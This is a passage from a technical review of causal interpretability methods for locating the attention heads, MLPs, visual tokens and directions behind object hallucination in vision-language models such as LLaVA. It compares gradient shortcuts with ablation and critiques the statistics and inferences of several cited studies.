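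The measured drop in accuracy depends on which language model judged the answers. The figures above come from DeepSeek-V3.2. With Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, LLaVA-7B's accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, from 62.09% to 60.64%, while LLaVA-NeXT-7B's fell by 3.0 points instead of 1.9. The reductions in hallucination were similar under both judges, so they are better supported than the differences in accuracy.

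MACI changes the model only when the probe flags a conflict, so it can harm an answer to a neutral question only when the probe flags one by mistake. By the first judge's figures, this happened on at least 6.5% of the neutral questions for LLaVA-7B. Jiang and colleagues do not report accuracy on neutral questions when the driving heads are always removed, so it is hard to tell how much harm the probe prevents.

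The probe may also respond to the prompt naming an object, rather than to a conflict between the prompt and the image. A question with a false premise names a particular object, while a neutral question may not, so a probe trained on such pairs could score well from this difference alone. Questions with a true premise, such as "Describe the dog in the image" for a picture of a dog, would test this. They would also show whether the driving heads carry false claims in particular or copy any object that the prompt mentions.

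## Faster estimates of a head's effect

Removing each of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 1,024 heads in turn on 500 samples takes 512,000 forward passes. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model took 61.3 milliseconds per generated token on one A40 graphics processor. At that speed, the full screen takes about nine hours if each pass generates one token, and longer if each generates a whole caption. LLaVA-1.5-13B has 1,600 heads and nearly twice as many parameters, so the same screen would take roughly three times as long. Most research groups can run this once, but repeating it for several prompts, scores and replacement values multiplies the time. A full screen is too slow for a treatment that chooses heads afresh for every word.

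Researchers have therefore looked for faster estimates. Those closest to a real intervention use gradients to approximate how the whole network would respond. Others measure only what a head adds at its own layer, how much its output depends on the image, or where it attends.

### Attribution patching

Let $s$ be the score, $a_h$ a head's output in the current run, and $a'_h$ the output that would replace it. Finding the exact effect, $s(a'_h) - s(a_h)$, takes a new run for each head. Attribution patching uses a first-order approximation instead:

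$$s(a'_h) - s(a_h) \approx \nabla_{a_h} s \cdot (a'_h - a_h)$$

The gradient $\nabla_{a_h} s$ is the rate at which the score changes with each number in the head's output. Backpropagation computes this gradient for every head in a single backward pass, so each sample needs one forward pass on each of the two inputs and one backward pass, however many heads the model has. For 500 samples, that is 1,000 forward and 500 backward passes. Zero ablation needs no second input because $a'_h$ is zero, and the estimated drop in the score is $\nabla_{a_h} s \cdot a_h$.

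The approximation assumes that the score keeps changing at its current rate, which can be badly wrong when attention is saturated. Suppose a later head's attention to the word "cat" is a logistic function of a number $z$. In the current run $z$ is 6, with the head under test contributing 8 and everything else contributing −2. Removing the head under test lowers the later head's attention to "cat" from 0.998 to 0.12, a drop of 0.88. But the curve is almost flat at $z = 6$, with a slope of about 0.0025, so the estimated drop is only 8 × 0.0025, or 0.02.

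The slope at $z = -2$ would give an estimate of 0.84, close to the true value. A researcher comparing two prompts can therefore check the estimate with little extra compute by calculating it from each run. If the two estimates differ greatly, the head's effect needs to be measured by actual patching.

The estimate also becomes less reliable as the change gets larger. Replacing a head's output with its output on a slightly different prompt is usually a small change, whereas setting it to zero or swapping the whole image may be a large one. Like removing one head at a time, gradients underestimate the importance of heads that can substitute for each other.

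### Causal Route Gating

Cheng and colleagues use the zero-ablation version in Causal Route Gating (CRG), a treatment for hallucination that chooses heads afresh for each word. They split each head's output into the part it takes from visual tokens, $O_h^{\text{vis}}$, and the part it takes from text, $O_h^{\text{txt}}$, which they call the head's visual and text routes. Each route has a gate, which is normally 1 and switches the route off at 0. If $\ell(g_{\text{vis}}, g_{\text{txt}})$ is the score with the gates at those values, the effects of the two routes are

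$$\Delta_h^{\text{vis}} = \ell(1,1) - \ell(0,1), \qquad \Delta_h^{\text{txt}} = \ell(1,1) - \ell(1,0)$$

For captions, the score is the log-probability of the current word. For yes/no questions, it is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". Switching off all 2,048 routes in LLaVA-1.5-7B one at a time would take about two minutes per word. CRG therefore estimates the effects as

$$\hat\Delta_h^{\text{vis}} = G_h \cdot O_h^{\text{vis}}, \qquad \hat\Delta_h^{\text{txt}} = G_h \cdot O_h^{\text{txt}}$$

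where $G_h$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the head's output. One forward pass supplies both routes for every head, and one backward pass supplies the gradients.

Splitting a head's effect into visual and text routes can reveal heads that screening whole heads would miss. Suppose a head's visual route lowers the log-probability of "chair" by 0.9 and its text route raises it by 1.0. Removing the whole head lowers the log-probability by only about 0.1, so the head looks unimportant. Removing only the text route would lower it by about 1.0.

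CRG looks for heads like this one, whose routes have opposite effects. It ranks them by a visual reliance index:

$$\mathrm{VRI}_h = \frac{|\hat\Delta_h^{\text{vis}}|}{|\hat\Delta_h^{\text{vis}}| + |\hat\Delta_h^{\text{txt}}|}$$

The published formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. CRG selects the heads with the lowest values, scales down their text routes and runs the step again. It cuts a head's text route by at least half if that route supports the current word and the visual route opposes it, and by at most half in the opposite case.

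The index does not account for the size of the effects. A head with effects of −0.001 and 0.010 gets a value of 0.09, while a head with effects of −0.4 and 1.0 gets 0.29. CRG would choose the first head, although changing it does almost nothing.

### How well the gradient estimates agree with real interventions

The exact effect of a route depends on the average gradient as its gate moves from 0 to 1, while the estimate uses only the gradient at 1. Cheng and colleagues show that if the gradient changes at a rate of at most $L$ along the way, then

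$$|\Delta_h - \hat\Delta_h| \le \frac{L}{2}\,\lVert O_h \rVert$$

for either route. An estimate larger than this bound must have the right sign. Measuring $L$ takes extra runs for each head, which defeats the purpose of the shortcut, but the formula does identify the risky cases. These are routes with large outputs whose gradients change quickly.

Cheng and colleagues also checked the estimates on 50 POPE questions. For each question, they took the 16 heads with the lowest visual reliance index and 16 random heads, then switched off each route and measured the actual change in the score.

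| Heads | Route | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest visual reliance | Visual | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Lowest visual reliance | Text | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Random | Visual | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Random | Text | 0.70 | 0.66 |

The estimate had the right sign for 93.1% of visual routes and 90.4% of text routes. It got both signs right for 86.7% of heads, so CRG would be wrong about whether the routes conflict, or in which direction, for about one head in eight.

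A full screen has to rank every head, so the correlations for random heads are the better guide to whether the faster estimates could replace it. They may still be too high, because the real interventions reused the stored computation for earlier positions and so disabled each route only at the position that produced the answer. Disabling it at every position would give later layers more opportunity to respond. But these correlations come from individual questions, while a screen averages each head's effect over hundreds of samples. Averaging reduces random errors but not a consistent bias such as saturation.

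Calculating the gradients and route effects for these estimates took only 12.7 milliseconds per word, compared with 55.1 for the forward pass. Most of the time CRG adds comes from running the step again with the text routes scaled down, which brings the total to 139.2 milliseconds per word. Peak memory use hardly changed.

### Results from route gating

CRG lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR-S from 52.8% to 34.2% and its CHAIR-I from 15.9% to 11.2%. The share of real objects that the captions mentioned rose slightly, from 77.3% to 77.8%, and the captions became a little longer. Shorter or vaguer captions therefore cannot explain this improvement, although they might explain the one from Sandhu and colleagues' treatment.

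Conflict between the routes is a less certain explanation. Cheng and colleagues regard a text route that supports a word against the visual evidence as the hallmark of hallucination. Treating only heads with this pattern gave a CHAIR-S of 34.7%, but treating only heads whose text route opposed a word that the visual route supported was almost as good, at 35.2%. Yet weakening opposition to a word should make that word more likely. Perhaps reducing the influence of text in those layers helps regardless of which route supports the word. Scaling down the text routes of random heads in the same layers would test this.

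Some of the POPE results also need correcting. For LLaVA on the questions about popular objects, Cheng and colleagues report an accuracy of 88.40% and an F1 score of 86.54%. Half of POPE's questions name objects that are present in the image, so an accuracy of 88.40% implies an F1 of at least 86.88%. Two of their results for Qwen2.5-VL are inconsistent in the same way.

### The log-probability increase

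A cheaper approach looks only at what a head adds to the residual stream. Qian, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Intervene-All-Paths*, measure how much a head's contribution raises the probability of a word if the model converts the stream into vocabulary probabilities immediately, skipping the rest of the network:

$$\mathrm{LPI}_{\ell,h}(w) = \log P(w \mid z^{\ell-1} + o_{\ell,h}) - \log P(w \mid z^{\ell-1})$$

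LPI stands for log-probability increase. Here $z^{\ell-1}$ is the vector just before layer $\ell$, at the position that produces the word $w$, and $o_{\ell,h}$ is the term that head $h$ adds there. The score for a head is its average LPI for correct words minus its average for false ones:

$$S_{\ell,h} = \overline{\mathrm{LPI}}_{\ell,h}(\text{correct}) - \overline{\mathrm{LPI}}_{\ell,h}(\text{false})$$

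A low score means the head favours hallucinated words. Qian and colleagues compare the correct and incorrect answers at the first generated token for short answers, and real and hallucinated object words for captions. The score resembles Yang and colleagues' contrastive score with the sign reversed.

Qian and colleagues call this a "text-to-text" score and use it to find heads that carry information from earlier text to the answer. But $o_{\ell,h}$ also contains whatever the head copied from the visual tokens, so the score does not isolate the text's contribution. Combining the score with CRG's split would isolate it with little extra computation.

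One forward pass per sample gives the score for every head. Ablation on a fixed caption needs one pass per head, since each pass covers all the words, so the score takes only about a thousandth as many passes. Qian and colleagues describe ablation as needing a full pass for every head at every generated word, which overstates the number needed for a fixed caption.

The score is faster to compute because it ignores later layers, but this can make it too low or too high. A head in layer 10 might write a signal that affects where a head in layer 20 attends. If the signal does not resemble any word, the first head gets a score near zero even though removing it would change the answer. Wang, Variengien and colleagues found heads of this kind in GPT-2 small, including four that affect where the heads that copy the right name attend. The score also misses anything a head writes at earlier positions,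 such as information about the image that it moves into the question. The score is too high when a head strongly promotes "chair" in the middle of the network and a later layer cancels it.

The score should be most reliable in the last few layers, where little computation remains between the head and the output. In early layers, the residual stream is often not yet in a form that the output matrix can decode, so the probabilities mean little. Unlike the score, a gradient accounts for all the later layers, although only approximately.

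Qian and colleagues set the output of the 20 lowest-scoring heads to zero and doubled the output of the 20 highest-scoring ones, which raised LLaVA's accuracy on adversarial POPE questions from 80.9% to 82.5%. Some of the selected heads must therefore affect the answers, but because they changed all 40 heads together, the result does not show how closely the ranking matches one from ablation.

### Comparing outputs with and without the image

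Vision-aware head divergence measures how far a head's output moves when the researcher takes the image away:

$$D_h = \lVert a_h(v, x, y_{<t}) - a_h(\varnothing, x, y_{<t}) \rVert$$

Here $v$ is the image, $x$ the prompt, $y_{<t}$ the text so far, and $\varnothing$ the absence of an image. Two forward passes per sample give the divergence for every head. A high divergence means that the head's output depends on the image, though perhaps indirectly. Earlier layers may already have copied visual information into the text positions, so a head that attends only to text can also have a high divergence.

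Distance has no sign and doesn't reflect what later layers do with the change. Suppose three heads each output two numbers, and removing the image changes those outputs by (5, 0), (−5, 0) and (3, 4). The divergence is 5 in every case. If the gradient of the score for "chair", the false object, is (0.2, −0.15) for all three heads, the estimated effects are 1.0, −1.0 and 0, so changes of the same size can promote the false object, oppose it or do neither.

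Attribution patching multiplies the same difference in outputs by the gradient. After running the model with and without the image, a researcher can therefore estimate a head's effect with one more backward pass. Without that step, divergence helps find heads that respond to the image, but it doesn't show which of them affect hallucination.

### Attention weights alone

The simplest shortcut is to select heads that attend mostly to text, or whose attention to the image falls when the model invents an object. This takes one forward pass per sample, and some evidence supports it. In *Mitigating Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) removed heads from LLaVA-1.5-7B one at a time to measure each head's effect on hallucinated words. The 20 most influential heads gave text 5.1 times as much attention as the image, compared with 1.5 times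 for the 20 least influential heads and 2.4 times for the average head.

However, Sun and colleagues chose the heads by their effects and then looked at their attention, which is the reverse of selecting heads by attention. Suppose that 18 of 20 hallucination heads attend mostly to text, but so do 20% of all 1,024 heads. Selecting by attention would then pick out about 205 heads, of which only 18, or 9%, would be hallucination heads.

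Selecting heads by attention would wrongly include head 4 in layer 31 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, which attends to text but had no influence on hallucinated words when Yang and colleagues tested it. Divergence would probably not reveal the mistake, because a head that helps with grammar and one that promotes false objects can both be insensitive to the image. The log-probability increase and the gradient estimates are more likely to reveal it, since both can be used to compare the head's effect on false words with its effect on true ones.

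Cheng and colleagues provide broader evidence of how common the problem is than a single counterexample does. On POPE questions about popular objects, they found a rank correlation of 0.58 between a head's attention to the image and the estimated size of its visual effect. Kim and colleagues, however, found no significant correlation in the same model. The difference may arise partly because Cheng and colleagues' estimate includes the attention weights, multiplied by the values and the gradient, whereas Kim and colleagues estimated contributions by disabling heads.

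A head's attention to the image did not predict the direction of its effect. The visual route favoured "no" in 50.3% of all cases and in 51.5% of cases among the tenth of heads that attended most to the image. Because "no" is the correct answer to half of POPE's questions, about half of the effects would favour "no" even if every visual route supported the truth. These percentages alone therefore do not establish Cheng and colleagues' interpretation that heads which attend to the image often supply harmful evidence. Separating the questions by their correct answer would show how often the visual evidence is harmful.

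To find heads that read the image, Qian and colleagues use a more careful score than total attention. At the first mention of a real object, they add up a head's attention to the part of the image that contains it. For an absent object, they add up the head's attention to the whole image. The score is the average for real objects minus the average for absent ones, so a head that attends to the same background patches regardless of the question scores poorly. The score does not measure what the head copies or whether the copied information affects the answer.

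### Attention followed by ablation

Sandhu and colleagues combined the two approaches by shortlisting heads whose attention to the image fell, then ablating those heads and some others. They used captions for 200 COCO images and kept 32 heads, which came from 19 of the model's 32 layers.

Sandhu and colleagues do not report how many candidates they tested or how many of the final 32 heads came from the shortlist, so we cannot calculate how often attention selects the right heads. They also kept the top 32 heads however small their effects were. Their full treatment worked about equally well with only the top 16, with a CHAIR-S of 24% in both cases, so the lower half of the list may add little.

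Their comparison with random heads supports the procedure as a whole, but not the attention ranking in particular. Training one set of heads chosen by attention alone and another by ablation alone would separate the effects of the two selection methods.

### When a shortcut needs confirmation

The table gives the number of passes needed to score every head in LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 samples.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | What ablation or patching should check |
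|---|---|---|---|
| Full ablation | 512,000, plus 500 with the model intact | 0 | |
| Attribution patching | 1,000 | 500 | Saturated attention and large changes |
| Route gradients, as in CRG | 500 | 500 | The same, and effects close to zero |
| Log-probability increase | 500 | 0 | Effects through later layers and earlier positions |
| Head divergence | 1,000 | 0 | Whether the head affects the answer, and in which direction |
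| Attention weights | 500 | 0 | Whether the head affects the answer, and in which direction |

A sensible compromise is to use a shortcut to choose perhaps 100 heads and then ablate those. Some heads outside the shortlist should be ablated too, because the shortlist alone cannot reveal what the shortcut missed. Testing the 100 heads and 50 random others on 500 samples takes 75,000 forward passes, about 15% of the full screen. The random group has to be reasonably large, because even if none of the 50 has a notable effect, about 6% of the remaining heads, or around 50, could still have one.

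A shortcut is enough on its own for shortlisting heads, or for choosing which heads to treat when the researcher will measure the treatment's effect on new images anyway. Researchers should ablate or patch a head before claiming that it drives hallucination, resists it, or has no effect on it.

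## Testing layers, MLPs, visual tokens and directions

A search over attention heads can miss the cause of a hallucination. The effect may be spread over so many heads that none stands out, as Kim and colleagues found for object naming, or it may come from an MLP, which the search does not test. It is sometimes easier to find which part of the image holds the relevant information than which component carries it. A single head can also carry several signals, so removing it also removes signals unrelated to the error. Researchers therefore also intervene on whole sublayers, visual tokens, the attention between chosen positions, and single directions within a component's activations.

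### Attention and MLPs

Before screening heads, Yang and colleagues set each attention module and each MLP in LLaVA-1.5-7B to zero in turn and recorded how much the probability of hallucinated words fell. On average, removing an attention module had 3.5 times the effect of removing an MLP, although attention modules have half as many parameters. They took this as a sign that hallucinations often stem from attention.

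The comparison covered only hallucinated words, without the subtraction for truthful words later used for heads, so attention modules may matter more for every word, not just hallucinated ones. Averaging over layers can also hide large effects with opposite signs.

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, found a larger role for MLPs using Fine-grained Cross-modal Causal Tracing (FCCT). They showed LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat 500 COCO images and asked whether each image contained an object that was in fact there. Adding Gaussian noise to the whole image lowered the probability of "yes". They then restored clean activity in one place at a time and measured the recovery rate, the share of the lost probability that came back.

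Each patch restored an attention output, an MLP output or the whole vector, in one of 32 layers and for one of seven groups of tokens. Three groups contained the visual tokens before, on and after the object. The other four contained the text next to the image, the object's name in the question, the later text, and the last token. This made 672 patches per image.

Attention mattered most at the last token in the middle layers, where it gathers information from earlier positions. The last token's attention to the object and to its name rose sharply around layer 15. The MLPs' effect shifted from the object's visual tokens in early layers to the object's name in middle layers and the last token in late layers. The effect of the whole vectors shifted similarly, but partly because restoring the last token's vector after the final layer always reproduces the clean answer.

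Li, Ye and colleagues used the recovery rates to build a treatment, Intermediate Representation Injection. At the last token, it adds the outputs of three influential layers to those of up to ten later ones:

$$\tilde{a}^{(l)} = a^{(l)} + \lambda \sum_{k<l} RR_k\, a^{(k)}$$

Here $a^{(k)}$ is the output of source layer $k$, $RR_k$ is its recovery rate and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The method then rescales the result to its original length and does the same for MLP outputs.

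| LLaVA-1.5-7B, adversarial POPE | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untreated | 78.96% |
| Attention outputs only | 84.93% |
| MLP outputs only | 85.07% |
| Both | 85.17% |
| Both, first ten layers only | 78.46% |
| Both, last ten layers only | 80.42% |

Attention and MLP outputs worked about equally well. Scores ranged from 84.93% to 85.17%, a difference of about seven answers on POPE's usual 3,000 adversarial COCO questions. The choice of layers mattered far more. The treatment also lowered CHAIR-S from 52.8% to 34.6%, while the captions became slightly longer and mentioned slightly more real objects.

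FCCT is compatible with the 3.5-fold difference because the two experiments measure different things. Yang and colleagues measured how much a false word depends on a component being present, while FCCT measures how much of the image's support for a correct "yes" passes through the component. FCCT also cannot distinguish evidence of the object from a general tendency to say "yes" when the picture is clear. Questions about absent objects would test this, since restoring clean activity should make "no" more likely if that activity carries evidence about the object.

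### Ablating visual tokens

Researchers can replace visual tokens to find out where in the input a model stores information about an object. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, replaced chosen tokens with an average visual token computed from 50,000 other images. An average is a safer replacement than zero because visual tokens have vectors with much larger norms than text tokens do.

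They chose simple images with one small object of the relevant kind, then kept those in which the model identified the object but failed to once noise covered it. They tested the models with descriptions, yes/no questions and open questions such as "What is on the bed?" The table shows the share of LLaVA-1.5's correct identifications that became wrong.

| Tokens replaced | Average number | Descriptions | Yes/no | Open questions |
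|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the object | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| On the object and next to it | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Highest gradient score for "yes" | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Unusually large vectors | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |

The last row tests whether the encoder stores a summary of the picture in a few background tokens with unusually large vectors. Removing those tokens had little effect, so the model mostly gets its information about the object from the tokens on and around it. The filter does not guarantee this result, because covering the object's pixels removes its information from every token. If the encoder had copied that information elsewhere, replacing only the local tokens would not change the answer.

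The filter left 4,318 images, but LLaVA-1.5's results for descriptions and yes/no questions probably come from only about 40, because every percentage in those two columns of the original table is a multiple of 1/39, or of 1/41 for random tokens. The contrast with random tokens is large enough to hold with so few images, but the advantage over the gradient scores in descriptions would be 28 images against 19. The results for open questions, which use about 90 images, and for a second model, LLaVA-Phi, support the same conclusion more firmly.

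Schaumlöffel and colleagues also replaced object tokens with an average and concluded that the essential information lies within the object's boundary. They counted any token that overlapped the object by even one pixel as an object token, which may explain why they needed no margin around the object. Removing these tokens harmed the models' ability to locate an object more than their ability to name it.

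Neo and colleagues also decoded the visual tokens into words at each layer. In LLaVA's best layer for each image, 23.7% of the tokens on an object decoded to the object's name. But the model may not use every readable token. In a picture of apples, some background tokens decoded to numbers that seemed to be a count, and replacing those tokens did not change the model's description.

These experiments cover only correct identification, because the filter excluded images in which the model named the object from its surroundings alone. A hallucinated object has no tokens of its own to remove, so a researcher could instead replace the tokens on objects that suggest it, such as the dining table in a picture where the model hallucinates a chair.

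### Attention knockout

Replacing a token removes its information from every later computation. Attention knockout is narrower because it stops chosen positions from attending to certain others in selected layers. It sets those attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, so the attention weights become zero. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) contrasts this with deleting a visual token. If knockout blocks only text tokens from attending to a visual token, other visual tokens can still attend to it and pass on its information.

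Knockout also raises the remaining attention weights, because they must still add up to one. Suppose a head puts 0.2 of its attention on the object, 0.3 on the rest of the image and 0.5 on text. Blocking the object raises the other two weights to 0.375 and 0.625. If the answer changes, the cause may be the missing object or the greater influence of the text.

Neo and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to the visual tokens on and next to the object. Blocking it in layers 1 to 10 had no effect on LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the open questions. Blocking it in layers 15 to 24 reduced accuracy to 82% of its normal level, and blocking it in all layers reduced accuracy to 67%. They concluded that the model extracts the object's identity directly from its visual tokens in the middle and late layers.

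Information about the object can also reach the answer by other routes. On the same set of questions, replacing those visual tokens left 13% of the correct answers, so about half of the answers needed the object's tokens but stayed correct when the direct route was blocked. The information could have travelled through other visual tokens, the question, or the words "It is a", which Neo and colleagues put at the start of each answer. Salazar and colleagues' warning about fallback routes applies here too, since the model may use some of these routes only when the direct one is blocked.

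Blocking attention from the last row of visual tokens to the others had no effect, so VLMs do not appear to rely on a summary of the image collected in that row, although earlier work had suggested they do. *What's in the Image?* (2024) used knockout on LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2 and likewise found that the middle layers mattered most. A quarter of the layers was enough for InternVL2, and half for LLaVA-1.5.

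### Sorting sublayers by outcome

The experiments so far mostly trace correct perception. Liu and colleagues looked for sublayers that behave differently when a model hallucinates. They tested Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-v1.6-7B, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, InternVL3-8B and InternVL3-14B on 1,000 adversarial POPE questions each. They added strong noise to all visual tokens, restored one attention or MLP sublayer at a time to its clean activity, and measured the sublayer's indirect effect on the logit difference between the correct and the wrong answer. They then compared each sublayer's effects between questions the model had answered correctly and questions on which it had hallucinated.

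Sublayers were kept if their effects on correct and hallucinated answers differed by a statistically significant amount that exceeded 0.3 standard deviations. Those with a larger effect on correct answers were labeled "grounding" (11 to 29 sublayers per model), and those with a larger effect on hallucinated answers were labeled "hallucination" (6 to 30 per model).

Among the three strongest sublayers selected in each group for each model, MLPs make up 13 of the 15 grounding sublayers and 8 of the 15 hallucination sublayers. A search limited to attention heads would have missed these MLPs.

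### The sign flip and the joint effects

In all five models, each tested on 400 further questions, restoring a grounding sublayer on average raised the score for the correct answer when the model had been right and lowered it when the model had hallucinated. Liu and colleagues call this a polarity flip and suggest that a bias from language redirects what these sublayers encode.

Sorting the questions by outcome is enough to produce such a flip. Suppose the score is 0 with noise, and restoring a certain sublayer always recovers a quarter of the difference between the noisy and clean runs. If the clean score is +4, the model is right and the effect is +1. If the clean score is −2, the model hallucinates and the effect is −0.5. In both cases, restoring the sublayer moves the score towards the clean answer, but in the second case that answer is wrong. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that restoring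 activity pulls the model towards its original answer, yet they treat the flip as a finding about the sublayers.

Language alone is also unlikely to explain the false "yes" if restoring activity from the clean image strengthens it. The noise changes the image but not the question, so any pull towards "yes" from the question alone is already present in the noisy run. The image therefore probably contributed to the error. For example, the model may have misread a shape or taken the surroundings as evidence for the object.

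Liu and colleagues also ran a check without patching. They converted the model's internal vector into answer scores after each layer and found that the grounding layers' contributions changed sign between correct and hallucinated answers in four of the five models. This check has the same weakness, because the layers' contributions add up to a final score that is positive for correct answers and negative for hallucinated ones, so some contributions must differ between the two.

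The patching results alone don't show that the hallucination group drives hallucination, despite its name. On hallucinated questions, restoring a sublayer from this group shifted the score slightly towards the correct answer on average in four of the five models.

To test whether the sublayers in a group do overlapping work, Liu and colleagues restored the whole group at once and compared the result with the single effects:

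$$\text{ratio} = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}(\text{group})|}{\sum_i |\mathrm{IE}(C_i)|}$$

The ratio averaged 0.32 across the models, groups and outcomes, and ranged from 0.07 to 0.69. They interpret this as strong redundancy, meaning several sublayers carry the same information.

The ratio would be 1 for independent effects only if they all had the same sign. Three sublayers with effects of +1, +1 and −1 could add up to +1 and still give a ratio of 1/3. The signs were mixed. In LLaVA, 68% of the grounding sublayers' effects on correct answers were positive. If all the effects were the same size and added up, the ratio would be 0.68 − 0.32, or 0.36. The measured value was 0.38. For Llama, both figures are 0.22. In Qwen3-VL, the measured ratio of 0.37 was well below the 0.66 expected from the signs, which does suggest overlap. But two sublayers that pass on the same signal one after the other would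 also look redundant.

### Scaling the two groups

The strongest test of the hallucination group is to weaken it during ordinary use. Liu and colleagues multiplied the outputs of its sublayers by 0.25 in Qwen3-VL and by 0.5 in the other models. In LLaVA they scaled only the ten strongest sublayers, because halving all 30 reduced accuracy by nine points. The rate of false "yes" answers fell by 40% to 76%, and accuracy fell by at most two points.

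In the three models that had a random control, scaling the same number of randomly chosen sublayers raised the hallucination rate by 0.7 to 7.2 points. The benefit therefore depends on which sublayers are scaled.

But stable accuracy doesn't show how often the model missed objects that were present. Half of POPE's questions name absent objects, so removing many false "yes" answers should raise accuracy unless the model also misses more of the present ones. Both kinds of error can be calculated from the published rates.

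| Model | Reduction in hallucination rate | False "yes" answers | Real objects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52% | 21 → 10 | 38 → 54 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 40% | 10 → 6 | 36 → 40 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 76% | 46 → 11 | 30 → 66 |
| InternVL3-8B | 64% | 39 → 14 | 19 → 54 |
| InternVL3-14B | 42% | 31 → 18 | 17 → 31 |

In every model, the treatment caused at least as many missed objects as it prevented false ones. It mainly made the models answer "no" more often. A group of sublayers that favours "yes" regardless of the image would explain this just as well as a group that causes hallucination.

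The counts are based on 400 questions for LLaVA and InternVL3-14B and 500 for the other models, because only these totals turn the published percentages into whole numbers of answers. Liu and colleagues describe a test set of 400 questions and another 100 for choosing the settings. The results for Qwen3-VL, Llama and InternVL3-8B therefore seem to include the 100 questions used to choose the settings.

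LLaVA's fall from 5.0% to 3.0% is a difference of four answers out of 200. Even if no answers changed in the opposite direction, all four changes would go the same way by chance one time in eight. The rate was just as unsteady across other group sizes, at 6.5% with the strongest three or five sublayers scaled down, 3.0% with eight or ten, and 4.0% with fifteen.

Setting the grounding group to zero reduced accuracy to 50–51% in all five models, so the models cannot do the task without it. In four models, the hallucination rate also fell to zero, because they answered "no" to everything. Liu and colleagues describe the contrast between the two groups as a double dissociation, but they removed one group completely and only weakened the other. The groups look much less different when the interventions are equally strong. Halving the grounding group changed accuracy by no more than two points,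 and InternVL3-14B's hallucination rate fell from 20% to 8%, although on only 50 questions about absent objects.

### Directions inside a component

Scaling a sublayer changes its whole output. A narrower intervention changes only one direction in its activity, meaning one particular combination of its numbers. Researchers often find this direction by taking the difference between the average activity on hallucinated and correct answers, or by training a probe to tell the two apart. Steering means adding or subtracting this direction while the model runs.

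Liu and colleagues tried both kinds of direction. Removing the difference between the averages from the hallucination group did not reduce hallucination in any of the three models they tested. Steering attention heads with probe directions reduced the hallucination rate by 4.1 points on average, compared with 7.4 for scaling whole sublayers. Only in InternVL3-8B did steering reduce it more than scaling, by 11.0 points compared with 10.0. On the test questions, that reduction again came from a shift towards answering "no", with about 22 fewer false "yes" answers and 26 more missed objects.

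They argue that a single direction is bound to have a limited effect because the leading one captures only 45–69% of the variance in the hallucination group's activity. This doesn't follow, because the share of variance a direction captures doesn't determine how much changing it would affect the answer.

This gap can also produce false positives when researchers patch a direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how. If $a_A$ and $a_B$ are a component's activity on two inputs and $v$ is a direction of length 1, patching from A into B gives

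$$a_B' = a_B + (v^{\top}a_A - v^{\top}a_B)\,v$$

In their example, a small network turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third. It therefore returns $x$, and only the third number carries the input through to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is always 0, though changing it would affect the output.

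If we run the network on 1 and patch from a run on 5, along the direction that combines the first two numbers equally, the hidden numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as in the run on 5, although the network never uses that direction. The first number varies with the input, and the patch transfers that variation to the second, which is normally inactive.

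Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. They trained a direction in one MLP to make the model choose the wrong name. Patching this direction removed 46.7% of the logit difference between the names, but patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name. When they took out the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix discards, which has no effect by itself, patching the rest removed only 13.5%. That matrix reduces 3,072 dimensions to 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions inside the MLP can contribute to this illusion.

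A direction in the residual stream passed the same test. Patching it reversed the model's preference both before and after the corresponding part was removed.

The MLP result could also mean that the layer contains two real signals that normally cancel, and that the patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely as a general explanation, because similar directions should exist in almost every MLP that lies between two components that communicate.

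A direction trained to turn a false "yes" into "no" could have the same problem. A good check is to patch the whole component, and to patch the direction again without the part that later computation discards. If the effect nearly disappears in either case, the direction may still be useful for steering, but it is poor evidence of where the hallucination comes from.

### Whole modalities as mediators

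Some studies look for mediators on a much larger scale and test whether an error comes through the image or the text. They use a causal graph of the model, and their conclusions depend on which arrows they leave out.

Li, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Treble Counterfactual VLMs*, assume that the image and text should affect the answer only after the model has fused them. They attribute hallucination to direct paths that bypass the fusion. With text $t$, image $v$, altered image $v_*$ and fusion $F$, they define the image's direct effect as

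$$Y(t, v, F(t,v)) - Y(t, v_*, F(t,v_*))$$

The fusion changes along with the image here, so this is a total effect by Pearl's definitions. Measuring a direct effect would require keeping the fusion at $F(t,v_*)$ in both terms. That is hard in a transformer because it has no separate fusion module and mixes image and text throughout its layers.

In practice, Li, Qu and colleagues estimate directions instead of effects on the answer. For images, they compare internal representations with and without random masks. For text, they compare true captions with false ones written by a GPT model. They then use the main direction of each difference to steer the model. On POPE's questions about popular objects, this raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 80.0% to 87.5% and improved both precision and recall. This improvement does not establish that hallucinations bypass a fusion step.

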